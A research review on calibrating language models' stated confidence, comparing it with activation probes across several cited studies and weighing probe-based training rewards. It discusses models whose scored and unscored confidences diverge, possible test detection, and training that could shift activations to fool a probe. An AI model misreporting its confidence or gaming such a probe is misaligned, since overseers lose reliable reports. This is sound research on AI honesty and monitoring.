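Eternis trained the model in the temperature test, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, from Qwen3-8B. It answers open questions about news events and states the probability that its answer is right. Sarfati and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.093 for its stated confidence and 0.044 for a probe on 3,020 responses to 302 questions. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts stated at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% were right 44%.

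However, the probe and the stated confidence both had an AUROC of 0.76, so the probe was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. Its probabilities were only better calibrated, and anyone with the same graded forecasts could have achieved much the same by replacing a stated confidence of 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%. This result alone therefore doesn't show that the activations held a better estimate than the one the model wrote down.

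Xi and colleagues tried such a correction on Qwen3-14B by rescaling its stated confidence. On trivia questions like those used to fit the correction, it lowered the ECE from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's 0.015. On three other sets of factual questions, the average ECE was 0.27 for the corrected confidence and about 0.06 for the probe. So this probe picked up information that carried over to new questions better than the rescaled confidence did.

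It is unclear which reward trained the Eternis model. Sarfati and colleagues say only that it was trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked outcomes. The prompts in its dataset give a score of −(1 − q)² for a right answer and −1 − q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward minus 1. The dataset comes from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), which trained its own forecasters with a reward that combined accuracy with an adapted Brier score. Eternis may have used the same reward, but Sarfati and colleagues list training with calibration rewards as a next step, which suggests it did not. The ECE of 0.093 is therefore not good evidence about what a calibration reward leaves uncorrected.

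### What the stated number tracks

If a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness, it may come from a different internal signal than the one that reflects the model's accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for two directions in the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Activations varied along one with how often the model answered a question correctly in 50 attempts, and along the other with the confidence it stated. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, where the cosine of the angle between them stayed below 0.04.

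Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately. The small cosine between the two probes' directions is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Probes with perpendicular directions can even give the same readings, if activity along one direction always rises and falls with activity along the other.

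Miao and Ungar used another method and got a different result. They subtracted the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, without solving the problem, the cosine between the two differences reached 0.26, a weak alignment. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Damani and colleagues also train their model to do both in one response, but Miao and Ungar's models had no calibration training, so we don't know whether training with a scoring rule would make the cosine positive.

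Kumaran's experiments suggest what the confidence signal might represent. Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence. It was told only afterwards that it could either show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight models, four question sets and several prompts, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probabilities predicted choice and correctness about equally well.

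Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness simply because the model uses it to decide when to abstain. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, that confidence will predict abstention perfectly, even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that could be explained by token probabilities. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The test relies on token probabilities capturing most of the evidence about correctness, which is doubtful in reasoning models.

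The activations of Google's Gemma 4 31B suggested the same thing. Right after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, a probe could predict whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. When Kumaran shifted the activations along a direction associated with stated confidence, the model's abstentions changed.

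If this is right, a stated 90% may mean something closer to "I stand by this answer" than to a probability. The model could be accurately reporting an internal state, but not the one users care about. This would also help explain why the models in Wang, Zhou and colleagues' experiment did not respond to the penalties. A model's readiness to commit can distinguish firm answers from shaky ones when the stakes are fixed, yet stay the same when the stakes change.

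### Information the model may not use

A probe shows that information is present in the activations. It doesn't show that the model believes it or that anything later in the computation depends on it. (A thermometer reading contains information about the air pressure too, since the two vary together, but the thermometer makes no use of it.)

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong value. A probe detected the planted errors almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.98), but its predictions of whether an error would spoil the final answer were close to chance. When asked for their confidence in a fixed format, the models used two extreme values, and answers at both extremes were wrong about equally often.

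Goel and colleagues trained their probe to detect errors rather than failures, so a probe trained on failures might predict failures better. Still, the experiment shows that a model can encode that its context contains an error without correcting it or lowering its stated confidence. We would want to see this encoded information affect what the model does before calling it a belief.

Some experiments offer partial evidence of such effects. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the forecaster's prompt one at a time and also inserted misleading ones. The probe's reading and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In 23% of the removals that clearly changed the forecast, the written reasoning stayed the same, but the probe's reading still usually moved with the forecast. However, the changes to the articles could have affected the probe's reading and the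 stated probability separately.

Intervening on the activations is a stronger test. Miao and Ungar added multiples of the stated-confidence direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and the model's average stated confidence on mathematics problems moved from 18% at one end of the range to 86% at the other. This shows that the confidence direction influences the stated number. Similar evidence for the accuracy direction would require changing the activations along that direction and finding that the stated confidence changes too.

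### Does a proper reward narrow the gap?

If a probe estimates success better than the model's stated confidence does, the model could earn more reward under a proper scoring rule. The Eternis forecaster was right on 70% of the answers it gave with 93% confidence. Stating 70% instead would improve the average Brier score on those answers by 0.23², or about 0.05. Across all its forecasts, an ECE of 0.093 implies that recalibrating would improve its Brier score of 0.190 by at least 0.093², or about 0.009. Training with a proper reward should push the model to make these improvements, whether or not it uses the signal that the probe reads.

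The table compares stated confidence in models with and without training under a proper scoring rule. The Qwen3-14B results come from Xi and colleagues, who applied the supervised method ConfTuner. The probes read the models that had no calibration training.

| Study and questions | ECE, stated, no calibration training | ECE, stated, calibration training | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
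| Damani and colleagues, six unfamiliar sets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Xi and colleagues, TriviaQA | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Xi and colleagues, three unfamiliar sets | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

In both studies, training brought stated confidence close to the probe's performance or past it. Damani and colleagues' probe was probably weak because it read only the final layer. Xi and colleagues found that probes work best in the middle layers and generalize less well to new questions when they read later layers. ConfTuner closed about 80% of the gap between stated confidence and Xi and colleagues' stronger probe on familiar questions, and 86% on unfamiliar ones.

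The table can't show what calibration training did to the internal signal, because nobody probed the trained models in it. Sarfati and colleagues did fit probes before and after training when they reproduced DCPO, which trains answers and confidence separately. On competition mathematics, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.89 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.93 for the trained model. The AUROC of the next best signal, the probability of the response's tokens, rose from 0.75 to 0.87. After training, the stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe once the researchers had rescaled it (0.125 against 0.143).

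The activations still ranked answers better than anything the model expressed, but by a smaller margin than before. DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, so this result is only an indirect test of the prediction. It suggests that calibration training can improve stated confidence without degrading the information in the activations.

### A well-scoring report and a sincere one

A smaller gap does not show that the model has started to report its internal estimate. A report is sincere if the model states the probability given by its internal estimate, and well-scoring if the stated probability matches how often its answers are right. A proper scoring rule gives a human forecaster who wants to score well a reason to be sincere, because she maximises the score she expects by reporting what she believes. Training rewards a model based on actual outcomes, so its reports can have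 one property without the other.

Suppose a model's internal estimate is 0.9 for a group of answers of which 70% are right. The training reward favours a report of 0.7, even if the internal estimate stays at 0.9. The model could learn to subtract 0.2 from its estimate, or to ignore the estimate and use some feature of the question that is correlated with a 70% success rate.

A stated confidence of 0.7 would serve users better, and they might not care how the model arrived at it. But the process matters when the questions change, because a correction learned in training may no longer fit. We can't tell from the training score whether a model relies on such a correction.

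A good score is also no evidence that a model's unscored statements are honest. ConfTuner applies its Brier loss only to the final number, but in about 22% of responses the model also states a confidence while reasoning. The two numbers differed by more than 20 percentage points in 0.5% of these responses in the original Qwen3-14B, and in 28% after ConfTuner training. The training improved the final number without a matching improvement in the earlier one, so the model often gave two incompatible confidences in the same response.

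This result doesn't require the model to detect tests or seek the grader's approval, although either would widen the difference between scored and unscored statements. Measures not used in training would give better evidence of sincerity. For example, researchers could check whether stated confidence after calibration training predicts when the model abstains, matches the confidence expressed in its reasoning, and changes when they alter the internal estimate.

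### Training a model to state an internal signal

Developers could directly train a model to match its stated confidence to an internal signal. Xi and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each training question from a reasoning model and scored them with the probe. They replaced every stated confidence, including those in the reasoning, with the probe's score, and used another model to discard responses whose wording no longer fitted the number. They then trained the base version of the same model on the remaining edited responses.

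Qwen3-14B's ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar questions and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones. The same procedure without the replaced numbers left the ECE on unfamiliar questions at 0.522. Among responses that stated a confidence both in the reasoning and at the end, only 0.1% had a gap of more than 20 points between the two. On unfamiliar questions, ConfTuner had a slightly higher ECE (0.125 against 0.113) but a better Brier score (0.136 against 0.147). Copying the probe made the model's statements more consistent, but it did not clearly beat training on outcomes.

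Xi and colleagues also tried training on the model's actual success rate across samples. This label was more accurate than the probe's score, but the resulting ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.227, twice as high as with training on the probe's scores. They suggest that a model can learn to state what its activations already encode but can only memorise the rest of its success rate. Training on the probe's scores also passes on the probe's errors. When the model chose the same wrong answer however the researchers ordered a question's options, the probe's average score was still 0.67, and the trained model was overconfident too.

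An earlier attempt, reported in Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), failed. Cacioli preregistered the method and success criteria. Google's Gemma 3 4B almost always stated near-maximum confidence, and that confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 on trivia questions, although a probe reached 0.81. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

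The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets. After training, the AUROC fell to 0.51, and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The project should have stopped there under the registered rules.

In an unplanned analysis, Cacioli then put the excluded questions back. The AUROC rose to 0.77, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.50. The model now stated either 5% or 95% confidence for almost every answer. Answers given 5% were right 22% of the time and those given 95% were right 77% of the time, for an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was again 50%.

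The planned experiment failed because its training data contained almost no examples of low confidence, so it provides little evidence about whether models can learn to state internal signals. The exploratory result is encouraging but needs replication, and Cacioli cautions that it doesn't show a change in the model's underlying ability to assess itself. The targets were also based on an answer key rather than a probe, so the model may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

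Other methods don't change the model's weights. Miao and Ungar read the accuracy estimate from the activations and then, in a separate pass, steer the stated confidence towards it, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold. They use a separate pass because steering confidence while the model solved a problem made its answers worse. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trains a separate predictor to estimate, before the model answers, what a probe would read afterwards. An application could show users that number beside the answer, but the model's own statements would be no more reliable.

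### Using a probe as a reward

Rewarding the model for agreeing with its probe would not ensure calibration. If q is the stated confidence and b is the probe's reading, the reward could be −(q − b)², which is highest whenever q = b, whatever the outcome. Training could raise this reward by moving the stated confidence towards the reading, or by changing the activations so that the reading moves towards the stated confidence. A model with q = b = 1 for every answer would get the maximum reward even if most of its answers were wrong.

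Adding the Brier score against the outcome helps only in part. With equal weights, the expected reward is

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) − (q − b)².

If the probe's reading b stays fixed at 0.9 when p = 0.7, the best report q is 0.8, halfway between them, so the probe's error makes the report inaccurate. If training can change the reading, the best result is q = b = p. The report is then correct, but its agreement with the probe is no longer independent evidence of sincerity, because the reward has trained the activations to match the report.

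Rewarding high probe readings instead of grading the answers would be riskier still, because training would favour any response whose activations resemble those of right answers, including confident misconceptions. Xi and colleagues' selection test applied a mild version of this pressure by picking the response with the highest probe reading from up to 32 samples. This improved little on a majority vote and often missed a correct answer among the samples.

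Xi and colleagues avoid the problem by computing all the probe's scores from the original model before training. Training can't change those scores, so the model can lower its loss only by changing what it says. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether teaching models to state a probe's reading would improve or degrade the internal signal. To find out, researchers could keep the original probe out of the reward, fit a new one after training, and test both on newly graded answers.
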